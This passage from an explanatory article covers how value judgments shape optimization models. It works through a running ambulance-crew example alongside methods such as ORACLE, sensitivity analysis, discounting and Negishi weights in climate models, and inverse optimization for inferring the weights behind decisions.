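Near-optimal plans can differ only in ways that the model represents. The ambulance model includes the number of rural crews but not where they are stationed, so none of its five near-optimal plans can help a manager worried about one remote valley.

### Measuring what a search has missed

Hop-skip-jump is a heuristic, so it is not guaranteed to find every important alternative. If none of the alternatives it generates combines wind power with gas, a planner may conclude that the combination is too expensive when the search just missed it.

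*ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) presents a method for measuring how much remains unexplored. It works on convex problems, in which any mixture of two permitted solutions is also permitted and scores at least as well as the same mixture of their scores. If the ambulance service could employ half-crews, it could choose (8.5, 1.5), the midpoint between (10, 0) and (7, 3), which saves 28.5 lives and is also near-optimal. So once we know a few near-optimal solutions, we know that every mixture of them is near-optimal too.

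ORACLE keeps two approximations of the near-optimal region. The inner one contains the solutions found so far and all their mixtures. The outer one is certain to contain every near-optimal solution. At each step, the method finds the point in the outer region that is farthest from the inner one, then uses the full model to find the near-optimal solution closest to that point. The inner region grows to include this solution. If the distant point was not near-optimal, the method also shrinks the outer region to exclude it. The search ends when the greatest distance between the two regions falls below a tolerance the user has set.

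Turan and colleagues tested ORACLE on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050, looking at the capacities of six kinds of power plant. They compared it with five heuristics, three of which appear in the table. The gap is the largest possible error in the capacity of any one kind of plant, in gigawatts (GW).

| Method | How it chooses the next solution | Guarantee | Gap after at most 200 steps |
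|---|---|---|---|
| Hop-skip-jump | Avoids what earlier solutions used | None | Almost the same as at the start |
| Random weights | Gives each quantity a random weight | Finds every corner of the region, given unlimited steps | About 4.5 GW |
| Minimum and maximum | Pushes each quantity to both limits, then uses random weights | Finds the limits of each quantity | About 4.5 GW |
| ORACLE | Heads for the largest gap | Reaches any set tolerance in a finite number of steps | 0.1 GW, after 144 steps |

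ORACLE got within 1 GW in 30 steps, and none of the five heuristics did so in 200. The comparison somewhat favors ORACLE because it uses the measure ORACLE was built to reduce. The random and minimum-maximum searches covered about as much of the region by volume as ORACLE, but they could not show that little of it was left to explore.

The minimum-maximum search and hop-skip-jump still missed some important plans. ORACLE found a near-optimal design with moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas, while the closest design from the minimum-maximum search had a lot of wind and no solar. Hop-skip-jump did worse. Its results could have led a planner to conclude that building a lot of wind power ruled out gas and solar, although a design with plenty of all three was within the cost margin.

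ORACLE's guarantee applies only to convex problems, which excludes any that require whole numbers of crews. It also covers only the quantities the analyst chose to explore. Each step gets harder as solutions accumulate, because the method must solve its own whole-number problem to find the largest gap.

### Varying what people care about

A search can cover every mix of power plants and still give people little information about what matters to them. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, therefore began with interviews. They asked 16 people with a stake in the future energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum, in Germany, what a good plan should achieve. They turned the answers into 11 attributes, including running costs, land use and truck deliveries to the campus.

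For most attributes, Bergup and colleagues put the technologies that raise it most in one group and those that raise it least in another. The model then used as much or as little of each group as it could, within cost margins from 1% to 30%. This search and a conventional one that varied one technology at a time produced 691 plans. The researchers then asked 11 stakeholders how much each attribute mattered to them and ranked all the plans for each person.

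The cheapest plan ranked between about 50th and 200th, depending on the stakeholder, and was in the top tenth for only three of them. No plan was in everyone's top tenth, but every plan in anyone's top tenth used a deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the data center at full capacity. The stakeholders could therefore agree on using those two heat sources fully, even though they disagreed about the rest of the plan.

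Starting from the attributes widened the range of results for four of them, including investment costs and the space taken up on campus. For most of the others, the conventional search had already covered nearly the whole range. Neither search could account for concerns that the model left out. Several stakeholders wanted a reliable supply, but the model did not represent reliability, so it played no part in the rankings. The interviews had revealed this omission, which searching within the model could not have done.

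ORACLE and the value-focused method address different risks, and an analyst could combine them. ORACLE can explore any weighted sum of a model's variables. If land use or running costs are weighted sums of those variables, ORACLE could map their range in a convex model instead of the range of power plants.

### Testing the model at its extremes

Extreme solutions often take a model far outside the conditions its builders had in mind, so an analyst should find out how the model behaves there before reading values into its results. Researchers in system dynamics, who simulate how stocks, flows and feedback change over time, use a standard check called an extreme-condition test. They set inputs to very high or very low values and compare the results with what would really happen. The test is one of 17 that Jay Forrester and Peter Senge proposed in 1980. Zagonel and Corbet's *Levels of Confidence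 in System Dynamics Modeling* describes the set as covering a model's structure, behavior and policy implications.

The ambulance model fails such a test. With 1,000 city crews, it predicts 3,000 lives saved a year, even if only a few hundred people in the city have emergencies in which an ambulance could save them. The model assumes that every crew saves as many lives as the first, and this assumption also affects the original result. Suppose that each city crew after the fifth saves only one life, because the first five reach most of the urgent cases. Maximizing lives saved then puts five crews in the city and five in rural areas, saving 25 lives, so rural areas no longer lack cover even though the objective hasn't changed.

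The objective function needs the same treatment. Suppose the service again subtracts 0.01 per hour of waiting, but records waiting only for patients whom a crew eventually reaches. A service with no crews would record no waiting and score 0, while one that saved eight lives with 1,000 hours of recorded waiting would score 8 − 10 = −2.

Extreme-condition tests seem worth the effort, though the evidence is thin. Wakeland and Hoarfrost applied the full set of tests to just one published model, timed each test and rated its benefits subjectively. They concluded that modelers should consider extreme-condition tests and not focus mainly on sensitivity testing, which changes inputs to see how far the results move. Passing an extreme-condition test also proves little on its own, because no single test can establish a model's validity, as *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical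 Fit of System Dynamics Models* (Sterman, 1983) argues.

### Finding the cause of a surprise

Tracking down the cause of a surprising result can uncover an error and improve the model, or teach its builders something about the system. *Diagnosing Surprise Model Behavior* (Mass, 1981) describes cases of both kinds. Before attributing a surprise to the value judgments in an objective function, the analyst should rule out the data, the constraints, the simulator and the optimizer as causes.

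The analyst starts with the data because they are often the easiest to check, and traces each input that the surprising feature depends on to its source. The analyst then looks for limits that everyone takes for granted and nobody wrote down. In Dantzig's diet problem, an analyst would have caught the vinegar error by checking the data and the bouillon cube error by looking for unwritten limits.

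The simulator is the part of the model that predicts what each solution would do. To test it, the analyst runs the surprising solution through a more accurate model. Crozier did this with power networks, whose operators decide which lines to switch off. The full equations are too slow to optimize, so operators often use simplified ones. Crozier chose 13 networks in which the best plan under the simplified equations was physically impossible. A search for near-optimal alternatives found a workable plan for every network. The impossible plans came from errors in the approximation, so they aren't evidence of the operators' priorities. Because Crozier chose networks where the simplified model was known to fail, the study doesn't show how common such failures are.

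The optimizer itself can cause a surprise, for example when several solutions tie for the best score. To check for a tie, the analyst can fix the score at its best value and then minimize and maximize the surprising feature. If the two answers differ, the solver's choice was arbitrary. A search for alternatives can also introduce oddities. Hop-skip-jump, for example, tends to disconnect power lines because it minimizes the number in use. In the Bochum study, some searches that maximized a group of technologies produced plans with very high investment costs and a lot of equipment that would never run. This happened because the searches were set to build as much as the margin allowed, not because any stakeholder wanted idle equipment or the cost objective rewarded it.

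### Removing only the objectionable feature

Once the other causes look unlikely, a minimal-edit test can show whether the formula rewards the feature people object to. The analyst copies the solution, removes that feature, changes as little else as possible and scores the result.

If removing the feature lowers the score, the formula rewards that feature, and the size of the drop measures how much. For example, moving one crew from the city to the countryside changes (10, 0) to (9, 1) and lowers the score from 30 to 29. Having no rural cover therefore scores higher, but only by one life a year. If the model's estimates could be wrong by two lives, that difference is too small to rely on.

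If changing a plan leaves its score the same, the formula doesn't favor either version. The plan (10, 0) leaves six units of the budget unspent, and spending them on new uniforms would not change the number of lives saved. This shows managers who dislike waste that their objective gives no weight to money.

If changing a surprising plan raises its score, that suggests the surprise came from the search rather than the formula. The plan (9, 0) leaves one crew idle and saves 27 lives. Sending that crew to the countryside raises the total to 29, so the formula scores the idle plan lower. Hop-skip-jump produced the plan because it was minimizing the number of crews deployed.

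The test works less well when features depend on each other. For example, moving a crew without its vehicle, or a vehicle without its crew, would save nobody, although moving both might lose only one life. A stricter version is to forbid the feature and rerun the optimizer, so that everything else can adjust. For the ambulance service, the best plan with at least one rural crew is (9, 1), so the simple edit had already given the correct loss.

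Even a falling score does not prove that the formula is wrong, because the optimizer may have found a good idea that nobody had considered. Partly for this reason, Chang and colleagues also tried generating alternatives at random, hoping that unexpected solutions would give analysts and decision-makers new ideas.

Suppose a more detailed ambulance model stations a rural crew at a highway junction with no houses nearby. The managers think this is a mistake and move the crew to the nearest town, but the number of lives saved falls. They find that the crew can reach three towns quickly from the junction but only one from the town. If their only objection is that the location looks odd, they should probably keep the crew at the junction. If they object because the crew would have nowhere to eat or sleep during a 12-hour shift, the optimizer's solution has revealed an attribute that their formula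 left out.

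## Sensitivity analysis: finding the value judgments that decide the result

A thorough inspection can produce a long list of value judgments, some of which don't affect the plan. Sensitivity analysis identifies the ones that do. The analyst changes an assumption, solves the problem again and checks whether the best solution has changed. The people in charge then know which disagreements they have to settle.

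### Switching values

Suppose the ambulance service's managers decide that a rural life should count w times as much as a city life. The score becomes 3x + 2wy. Only three plans can be the sole winner: (10, 0), which scores 30, (4, 6), which scores 12 + 12w, and (0, 8), which scores 16w. The first two tie when 30 = 12 + 12w, so w = 1.5. The last two tie when 12 + 12w = 16w, so w = 3. These are switching values, the values of a weight or assumption at which the best solution changes. The best plan is (10, 0) if w is below 1.5, (4, 6) if it is between 1.5 and 3, and (0, 8) if it is above 3.

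Two managers who set w at 1.6 and 2.9 disagree a lot about how much weight to give rural lives, but they want the same plan. Two others, at 1.4 and 1.6, nearly agree, yet their plans differ by six rural crews. Only the second pair needs to resolve their disagreement to choose a plan.

A switching value depends on the other assumptions. If the service also subtracts c lives from the score for each unit of budget it spends, c hardly matters at w = 1. The best plan remains (10, 0) for any c below 3, because a city crew costs one unit and saves three lives. But if w is 2, the best plan changes from (4, 6) back to (10, 0) once c passes 1.

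### The price of a constraint

The shadow price of a constraint is how much the best achievable score changes when the service relaxes that constraint by one unit. At w = 1, an eleventh crew would save three more lives a year, so the staffing limit has a shadow price of 3. The budget has a shadow price of zero because six units are already unspent.

If at least two rural crews are required, the best plan is (8, 2), and each required rural crew means one fewer life saved a year. Managers who thought of a rural minimum as a basic entitlement may still want it, but they now know how many lives it gives up. This rate holds only up to six rural crews. Beyond that, the budget has run out, so each additional rural crew replaces two city crews and means four fewer lives saved a year.

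Shadow prices also depend on the weights, as the table shows.

| Weight on a rural life | Best plan | Value of one more crew | Value of one more budget unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | (10, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| 1.5 to 3 | (4, 6) | 6 − 2w | 2w − 3 |
| Above 3 | (0, 8) | 0 | w |

In the middle row, an extra unit of budget lets the service replace a city crew with a rural one, which gains 2w points and loses 3. At w = 2, the score rises by one point, but the number of lives saved falls from 24 to 23. A manager would therefore be wrong to read the shadow price of one point as one more life saved.

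### The share of weights that favors each plan

Switching values are easy to read when only one weight is uncertain. With five or ten uncertain weights, the boundaries between plans become surfaces in too many dimensions to picture. In stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which Lahdelma and colleagues introduced in 1998, the analyst instead draws thousands of sets of weights at random from a plausible range, ranks the plans under each set and reports the percentage of sets in which each plan comes first.

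For the ambulance service, suppose w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5. That range is three units wide. (10, 0) is best over one unit of it, (4, 6) over one and a half units and (0, 8) over half a unit, so their shares are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

*A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes three standard measures. The rank acceptability index is the probability that an option takes a given place in the ranking. Among these three plans, (4, 6) is never last, while (10, 0) is last for 54% of the weights. The central weight vector is the average of the weights that put an option first, and it represents that option's typical supporter. Here it is 1 for (10, 0), 2.25 for (4, 6) and 3.25 for (0, 8). The confidence factor is the probability that an option comes first for its typical supporter, given the uncertainty in the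 data. If there is a one-in-four chance that a rural crew saves four lives instead of two, the confidence factor of (10, 0) is 75%, because four lives per rural crew would make (4, 6) better even at w = 1.

The percentages depend on a choice that the analyst makes at the start. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) explains that the method takes a probability distribution over the weights as an input. Suppose the analyst had instead asked how many rural lives a city life is worth, which is 1/w. The same range of opinion would then run from 2/7 to 2. If every value in that range is equally likely, the shares become 78% for (10, 0), 19% for (4, 6) and 3% for (0, 8), so the favorite changes without any change in opinion. An analyst who reports shares should also report the switching values, since those don't depend on the distribution.

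### When assumptions interact

Changing one assumption at a time can miss the combinations that matter. Suppose the service isn't sure whether a rural crew saves one or two lives a year, or whether w should be 1 or 2. With the lower value of each, the best plan is (10, 0). Raising either number alone leaves the plan unchanged, so someone testing them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Raising both together moves six crews to the countryside.

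Variance-based global sensitivity analysis varies everything at once and divides up the resulting spread. If Y is the output and Xᵢ is one of the inputs, the first-order Sobol' index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The first-order index is the share of the variance in Y that Xᵢ explains on its own. *Solving stochastic climate-economy models* (2024) explains that the total-order index adds every interaction between that input and the others. In the ambulance example, if Y is the number of rural crews and all four combinations are equally likely, the four values of Y are 0, 0, 0 and 6. Each assumption has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total-order index of 2/3, and the difference is the interaction that the simpler test missed. Calculating the indices takes a lot of computing time because it requires many model runs.

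An assumption can cause high variance in the score without affecting the decision. If each city crew might save anywhere from three to five lives, the plan (10, 0) saves between 30 and 50, but at w = 1 it is the best plan across that whole range. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) therefore compares Sobol' indices with information value, which is how much a decision-maker would gain by learning the true value of an input before choosing. In its example, a decision about whether to pay for a mitigation measure, changing the discount rate drastically altered how sensitive the decision was to each input but left the first-order indices unchanged. The way to find decisive value judgments is to analyze the choice of plan, or the loss from choosing wrongly, rather than the score.

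### Letting officials set weights by choosing projects

These methods show what effect a weight would have, but somebody still has to choose the weight. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) published a procedure for choosing it in its 1972 *Guidelines for Project Evaluation*, by the economists Partha Dasgupta, Stephen Marglin and Amartya Sen. Marglin (1973) explained the reasoning in *The Essentials of the UNIDO Approach to Benefit-Cost Analysis*. Ideally, a government would announce how much more a dollar is worth to a poor family than to a rich one, and its planners would apply that weight everywhere. Marglin thought this would take a long time to achieve, if it could be achieved at all, so the guidelines start from the projects instead.

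His example is an irrigation dam. The planner prepares one design that gives nearly all the water to large commercial farms, where it raises total consumption most, and another that gives it to subsistence farmers. The planner then calculates the switching value, the weight on the subsistence farmers' income at which the two designs are equally good, and presents it with both designs. An official who picks the subsistence design has accepted a weight above the switching value, and one who picks the commercial design has accepted a weight below it. After enough projects, the range of weights consistent with officials' choices may narrow to nearly a single number, which planners can then apply in advance.

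The ambulance service could do the same. Managers who choose (4, 6) put w between 1.5 and 3. Suppose they can later buy a vehicle that would save four lives in the city or two in the countryside, so the switching value is 2. If they station it in the city, w must be between 1.5 and 2.

Some economists wanted to count only total consumption, on the grounds that distribution is a political matter. Marglin replied that ignoring distribution is not neutral, because the rich are usually better placed to profit from public investment and inequality therefore tends to persist. Others argued that taxes could correct the distribution afterwards, but Marglin answered that wealthy people generally have the political power to avoid such taxes.

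The procedure gives political choices to accountable officials, but it assumes that their choices are consistent. If the managers later turned down a rural project with a switching value of 1.2, no single w would fit all their decisions. They might have been careless, or they might care about something that neither project's score includes. Planners also keep some influence, because they decide which designs the officials see. Officials see the switching value before they choose, whereas inverse optimization infers weights from decisions people have already made.

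### Discounting the future in climate models

Marglin treated the discount rate, which sets how much future consumption counts relative to present consumption, as the same kind of political weight. He thought market interest rates were only tangentially relevant to it. Climate economists have argued for decades about how much market rates should matter, and the results of their models can depend heavily on the answer.

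The best known is DICE, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first built around 1990. It balances the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, and governments have used it to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. In Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, the objective function adds up L × c^(1−η)/(1−η) over time, where L is population and c is consumption per person, and multiplies each period by a discount factor. This is the iso-elastic function from the Norwegian helicopter study, applied to generations instead of regions. The simplest version gives this discount rate on consumption:

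r = δ + ηg

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, which discounts people's well-being just because they live later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Nordhaus used δ = 1.5% and η = 1.45 in the 2016 version. If consumption grows by 2% a year, $1 of damage a century from now counts as about 1.3 cents today. With δ = 0.5% and η = 1, it counts as about 8.4 cents.

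Of these three numbers, g is a forecast, while δ and η are value judgments, at least when the model is used to recommend policy. Barrage and Nordhaus set δ and η to match market interest rates and returns. In their 2023 working paper of the same title, they explain that they aren't endorsing the resulting distribution between generations, any more than a marine biologist passes moral judgment on what whales eat. That defense works for a forecast, but a government that adopts the model's best policy as its target needs a further argument for why market behavior should determine what it owes to people not yet born.

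The optimal warming by 2100 was 3.5 °C in the 2016 version of DICE and 2.6 °C in the 2023 version. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* puts the 2013 version's optimum 0.2 °C below the 2016 figure. Between 2016 and 2023, Nordhaus and Barrage changed the model's discounting to adjust for uncertain growth and the financial risk of climate investments. They also raised the damage from 3 °C of warming from 2.1% to 3.1% of output, and changed the carbon cycle and the treatment of other greenhouse gases. Because so much changed at once, comparing the two versions can't show how much of the difference came from value judgments.

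Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020), in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, changed the 2016 version step by step. They updated its climate science, adopted a damage estimate of 6.7% of output at 3 °C, and then revised its assumptions about other gases, carbon removal and the speed of emission cuts. They based the ethical parameters on a survey of 173 experts. The "median view" uses the middle answer for each parameter, which gives δ = 0.5% and η = 1. The "median path" runs the model once for each expert and takes the middle result. In the table of their results, factual assumptions change by row and ethical ones by column.

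| Optimal warming by 2100 | Nordhaus's discounting | Median path | Median view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2016 model | 3.5 °C | 3.0 °C | 2.4 °C |
| New climate science and damages | 2.2 °C | 2.0 °C | 1.7 °C |
| All updates | 2.0 °C | 1.8 °C | 1.4 °C |

The optimum is 2.0 °C with Nordhaus's ethics and the updated facts, so someone could accept a 2 °C target without giving up Nordhaus's view of future generations. It is 2.4 °C with the experts' median ethics and his original facts. The two kinds of assumption also interact, because switching to the median view lowers the optimum by 1.1 °C in the original model but by only 0.6 °C after all the updates.

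The results also serve as an acceptability analysis that uses real opinions instead of random weights. Across the 173 experts, 76% of the runs kept warming below 2 °C and 32% kept it below 1.5 °C. A different group of experts might have produced different shares. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* reports that philosophers, like economists, largely support a discount rate of 2%, but that this agreement hides important ethical differences. Those differences could matter if growth changed. With 2% growth, δ = 0 and η = 1 give a rate of 2%, and so do δ = 1% and η = 0.5. If growth fell to 1%, the first pair would give 1% and the second 1.5%.

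Damage estimates combine factual questions, such as how much crops will suffer, with partly moral ones, such as the price of a lost coral reef. Even the factual questions are in dispute. Barrage and Nordhaus have reservations about the research behind the higher damage figures, though they also test a version with damages three times their own.

In their tests, the social cost of carbon for 2020 is $32 a ton at a constant discount rate of 5% and $485 at 1%. A 2 °C limit passes their cost-benefit test if the discount rate is 2% or if damages are three times as high. Even under their preferred assumptions, the limit costs little by the model's own measure. Compared with current policy, the optimum, at 2.6 °C, adds $120 trillion to the present value of the world's consumption, and the 2 °C path adds $107 trillion. The difference is about 0.2% of the present value of total consumption, so the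 2 °C path is near-optimal by any of the margins that energy planners use. The objective therefore gives little reason to insist on either 2.0 °C or 2.6 °C.

Changing the discount rate doesn't overturn every conclusion. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds that policies chosen to hold up across uncertain models are stringent. Using a second, higher discount rate generally made policy less strict but left that finding intact. The researchers suspect that a high enough rate would weaken it. Calculating the rate at which the finding fails would be more informative than testing two rates.

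### Weighting regions by wealth

Discounting is debated publicly, but Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, drew attention to an ethical assumption that most users of climate models had never heard of. The assumption arises in models that divide the world into regions, such as RICE, the regional version of DICE. In these models an extra dollar does more good in a poor region than in a rich one, so maximizing total well-being would mean moving money from rich to poor until incomes were equal. Modelers considered such transfers unrealistic and blocked them with Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi.

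The modeler first runs the model with no trade or transfers between regions, then calculates how much well-being an extra dollar adds in each region and period. Each region's weight is the inverse of that number. The modeler then reruns the model with these weights, which make a dollar count the same everywhere by giving more weight to people in rich regions. If well-being is the logarithm of consumption, a person who consumes $50,000 a year gets ten times the weight of one who consumes $5,000. With η = 1.5, the ratio is about 32.

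Stanton objects that modelers accept the diminishing value of money when they compare generations, where it justifies spending less on people in a richer future, but suppress it when they compare regions. The technical rationale for Negishi weights is that they reproduce the outcome of competitive markets and yield a single worldwide carbon price, which cuts emissions at the lowest total cost. But the weights combine a prediction (rich countries will not send large transfers) and a value judgment (rich people's well-being counts for more) in a single number.

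Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, separates them by ruling out transfers with an explicit constraint and giving everyone's well-being equal weight. In RICE, this raises the optimal worldwide carbon price by about 15%. If rich and poor regions can have different carbon prices, total emissions fall by 21%. Africa accounts for most of the rise in the worldwide price, because it has the highest damages and the fastest population growth, and Negishi weights give its people the least influence. Lang also proves that equal weights could lower the price if poorer countries suffered less from warming or bore more of the cost of preventing it, so the direction was not obvious before he ran the model.

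A 15% change is small next to the fifteenfold range that discount rates produce. Negishi weights may be the better hidden value judgment, but they affect the recommended emissions cuts far less than the discount rate does. The weights have more effect on who pays, since removing them allows higher carbon prices in rich countries and lower ones in poor countries.

### Varying the form of the objective

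Varying the parameters in DICE could not have revealed the problem with Negishi weights, because DICE treats the world as a single region and has no regional weights to change. Hänsel and colleagues likewise kept the form of Nordhaus's objective and updated only its parameters. They list other ethical frameworks that this leaves out, including prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

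The form of the damage function imposes similar limits. In DICE, damage rises with the square of warming, so 6 °C always does four times as much damage as 3 °C. If 3 °C of warming destroys 3.1% of output, 6 °C must destroy about 12.5%. The economist Martin Weitzman thought that implausibly low and, as *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) recounts, proposed adding a steeper term so that 6 °C would destroy half of output. Producing that loss with the squared term alone would raise damage at 3 °C to 12.5%.

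The ambulance formula has the same limitation. No value of w makes five crews on each side the single best plan under the weighted sum, yet that plan is best when the service multiplies city and rural benefits together. Although w affects which plan scores best under the weighted sum, it has no effect under the multiplication rule because it scales every plan's score by the same amount.

Analysts therefore need to vary the structure of an objective as well as its numbers. They can change the rule for combining benefits, add an attribute or alter the time horizon, which matters a great deal in liver allocation. It helps to change one structural feature at a time. *The mortality cost of carbon* adds deaths from temperature changes to the 2016 version of DICE but keeps its discount rates, existing damage function and baseline emissions, so any change in the best policy comes from counting those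 deaths.

The ambulance service could score its main candidate plans under several rules. The plan (4, 6) is best for the worse-off party and for any weighted sum with w between 1.5 and 3. It reaches 96% of the best score under the product rule, but only 80% under the plain count of lives saved. Managers who can't agree on a formula might settle on that plan if they all accept saving six fewer lives a year than the maximum.

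## Inverse optimization: inferring the values behind a decision

Inverse optimization starts from a decision that somebody has made and calculates which objective functions would make it optimal, whereas sensitivity analysis starts from a set of weights and finds the best plan. This helps when the analyst can't read the objective function, perhaps because a company keeps it secret or a committee never wrote it down. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021), a survey of the field, calls the usual search for the best decision the forward problem and the search for the objective behind a decision the inverse problem.

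### From a plan back to its weights

Suppose an auditor learns that the ambulance service has chosen four city crews and six rural ones. The auditor knows the staffing limit, the budget and how many lives each crew saves, but not w, the weight on a rural life in the score 3x + 2wy. From the switching values found earlier, the auditor can infer that w is between 1.5 and 3. Larger problems have too many plans to compare one by one, so analysts infer the weights from the conditions that every optimum of a linear program satisfies.

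If the forward problem is to minimize θᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b, and x̂ is the observed decision, the inverse problem is:

minimize ‖θ − θ̂‖ subject to Aᵀλ = θ, λ ≥ 0 and (Ax̂ − b)ᵀλ = 0

Here θ is the unknown list of weights, θ̂ is the analyst's starting guess, and λ contains one shadow price for each constraint. The first condition makes each weight equal the total shadow price of the resources that one unit uses. The last sets the shadow price to zero for any constraint that is not at its limit. According to the survey, Ahuja and Orlin showed in 2001 that the inverse problem can be written as a linear program, so it is about as easy to solve as the forward problem.

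In the ambulance example, let s be the marginal value of a staff place and b the marginal value of a budget unit. The plan (4, 6) uses up both resources, so neither value has to be zero. A city crew takes one staff place and one budget unit, so s + b = 3. A rural crew takes one staff place and two budget units, so s + 2b = 2w. Solving these gives b = 2w − 3 and s = 6 − 2w. Neither value can be negative, which gives the same range for w, 1.5 ≤ w ≤ 3.

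The decision narrows w only to the range from 1.5 to 3. If the auditor's starting guess were w = 1, the inverse program would return 1.5, the nearest value that fits the decision. If the guess were 5, it would return 3. Either number alone would reflect the auditor's guess as much as the service's values, so the auditor should report the whole range.

### Decisions that fit no objective

Real decisions are often slightly worse than optimal. Suppose the service runs four city crews and only five rural ones, leaving one staff place and two budget units unused. The shadow prices of staff and budget must then both be zero, and the only objective that fits exactly gives no value to any crew.

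Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015), in *Inverse Optimization*, handle this by adding an error term, ε. Their method looks for the smallest change to the decision that would make it optimal for some objective:

minimize ‖ε‖ subject to Aᵀλ = θ, θᵀ(x̂ − ε) = bᵀλ, ‖θ‖₁ = 1 and λ ≥ 0

The condition ‖θ‖₁ = 1 rules out an objective whose weights are all zero. They prove that the solution's weights are the coefficients, suitably scaled, of the constraint nearest to the decision. By straight-line distance, the constraint nearest to (4, 5) is the staffing limit, x + y ≤ 10. Its coefficients are equal, so a rural crew is worth the same as a city crew, and w = 1.5. For the plan (3, 6), the nearest constraint is the budget, x + 2y ≤ 16, which makes a rural crew worth twice as much as a city crew and gives w = 3. Moving one crew therefore doubles the inferred weight. The 2021 survey warns of this kind of instability.

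The inferred w also depends on how the analyst measures error. Instead of distance, the analyst can measure how far the decision's score falls below the best score. For (3, 6), every w from 1.5 to 3 gives the same shortfall of three points, so this measure returns the whole range, while distance returned only w = 3. Minimizing distance has better statistical properties when there are many observations, but it is often much harder to compute.

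Chan, Lee and Terekhov also propose a measure of fit that, like R² in regression, runs from 0 to 1 and never falls when the model gains variables. A high value may therefore only reflect a bigger model.

Treating every departure from the optimum as error can produce a badly wrong objective when the decisions come from people who want different things. Dong and Zeng (2018), in *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, give an example in which everyone wants two quantities, x₁ and x₂, to be as small as possible. The permitted choices form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (−0.2, 1.2) and (1.2, −0.2). Half the people care more about x₁ and choose points toward the second corner, and the other half choose points toward the third. The average choice is (0.375, 0.375), which is inside the triangle and optimal for no objective. The best-fitting point on the boundary is (0.5,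 0.5), on the side opposite (0, 0). This point is optimal only for objectives that maximize x₁ + x₂, the opposite of what everyone wants. Dong and Zeng instead infer several objectives at once, along with how people's priorities among them vary.

### Mistaking a rule for a weight

If the analyst's model is wrong, even a decision that fits it perfectly can mislead. Suppose the ambulance service counts all lives equally but has a rule that at least two crews must be rural. It chooses (8, 2). An auditor who doesn't know about the rule sees four budget units left over, so the price of budget is zero. The equations become s = 3 and s = 2w, whose only solution is w = 1.5. The auditor wrongly concludes that the service values a rural life at 1.5 city lives.

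Adding the rule to the model replaces the single, incorrect value of w with a range. The rule gets its own multiplier, r, and the second equation becomes s = 2w + r. Since r can't be negative, w can be anything up to 1.5, including the true value of 1.

The auditor had reason to doubt the first result, because at w = 1.5 every plan with ten crews, up to six of them rural, scores 30. That weight is consistent with (8, 2) but doesn't explain why the service chose it over (9, 1) or (5, 5). The auditor can also distinguish the weight from the rule by waiting for conditions to change. If better vehicles let each city crew save 3.5 lives instead of 3, a service with w = 1.5 would switch to (10, 0), while a service with the rule would stay at (8, 2).

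Analysts can try to infer the constraints as well as the weights, but *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions* (Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi, 2022) points out that an analyst who can choose the constraints can make any decision optimal. The paper therefore uses rejected decisions as well as accepted ones. If the ambulance managers had turned down (10, 0) and (9, 1) before accepting (8, 2), a minimum of two rural crews would be a natural explanation.

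### What oncologists want from a treatment plan

Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi developed their method for radiotherapy, where a plan has to deliver enough radiation to a tumor while sparing the healthy organs around it. A planner designs a treatment and sends it to an oncologist, who accepts it or returns it with instructions. This can take several rounds, partly because the oncologist's criteria differ from the written guidelines. In Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi's breast cancer data, most accepted plans failed at least one guideline, and oncologists can also reject plans that meet every guideline. The method infers the constraints that separate accepted plans from rejected ones, which gives planners a better idea of what the oncologists will approve.

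In an earlier paper, *Generalized Inverse Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Cancer Therapy*, Chan, Craig and colleagues (2014) start from a treatment plan that is not quite efficient and calculate the weights that make it close to optimal. Dong and Zeng report that weights inferred this way led to clinically acceptable treatments. In *Objective Selection for Cancer Treatment*, Ajayi, Lee and Schaefer ask which objectives belong in the formula. They found that a small set learned from past prostate treatments closely represented the clinicians' unstated preferences.

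These results show that inferred objectives can reproduce expert judgment, but not that the judgment was right. If oncologists had habitually spared one organ more than the medical evidence supports, the inferred weights would reflect that habit, and planning software built on them would repeat it.

### Welfare weights in taxes and algorithms

Economists use the same reasoning to infer a policy's welfare weights, meaning how much a given improvement in one person's life counts compared with the same improvement in another's. In 1978, Vidar Christiansen and Eilev Jansen inferred such weights from Norway's indirect taxes. More recently, Nathaniel Hendren and others have inferred them from income taxes, based on what it costs to move money between groups (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, *What Do Policies Value?*, 2025).

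Suppose that giving poor households an extra dollar costs the government $1.20, because some of them work less and pay less tax, while a dollar of tax cuts for rich households costs only $0.80, because they earn more and pay more tax on it. If the current tax schedule is optimal, the government must value a dollar for the poor 1.5 times as much as a dollar for the rich. Optimality is a large assumption, since a tax schedule may also result from lobbying, compromise or neglect.

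A method that appears to use no weights can still imply some. To evaluate a price change, economists often average the compensating variation, the payment that would leave each person as well off as before. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, cite an argument by Backus and colleagues that this average favors people with high incomes, much as Negishi weights do in climate models.

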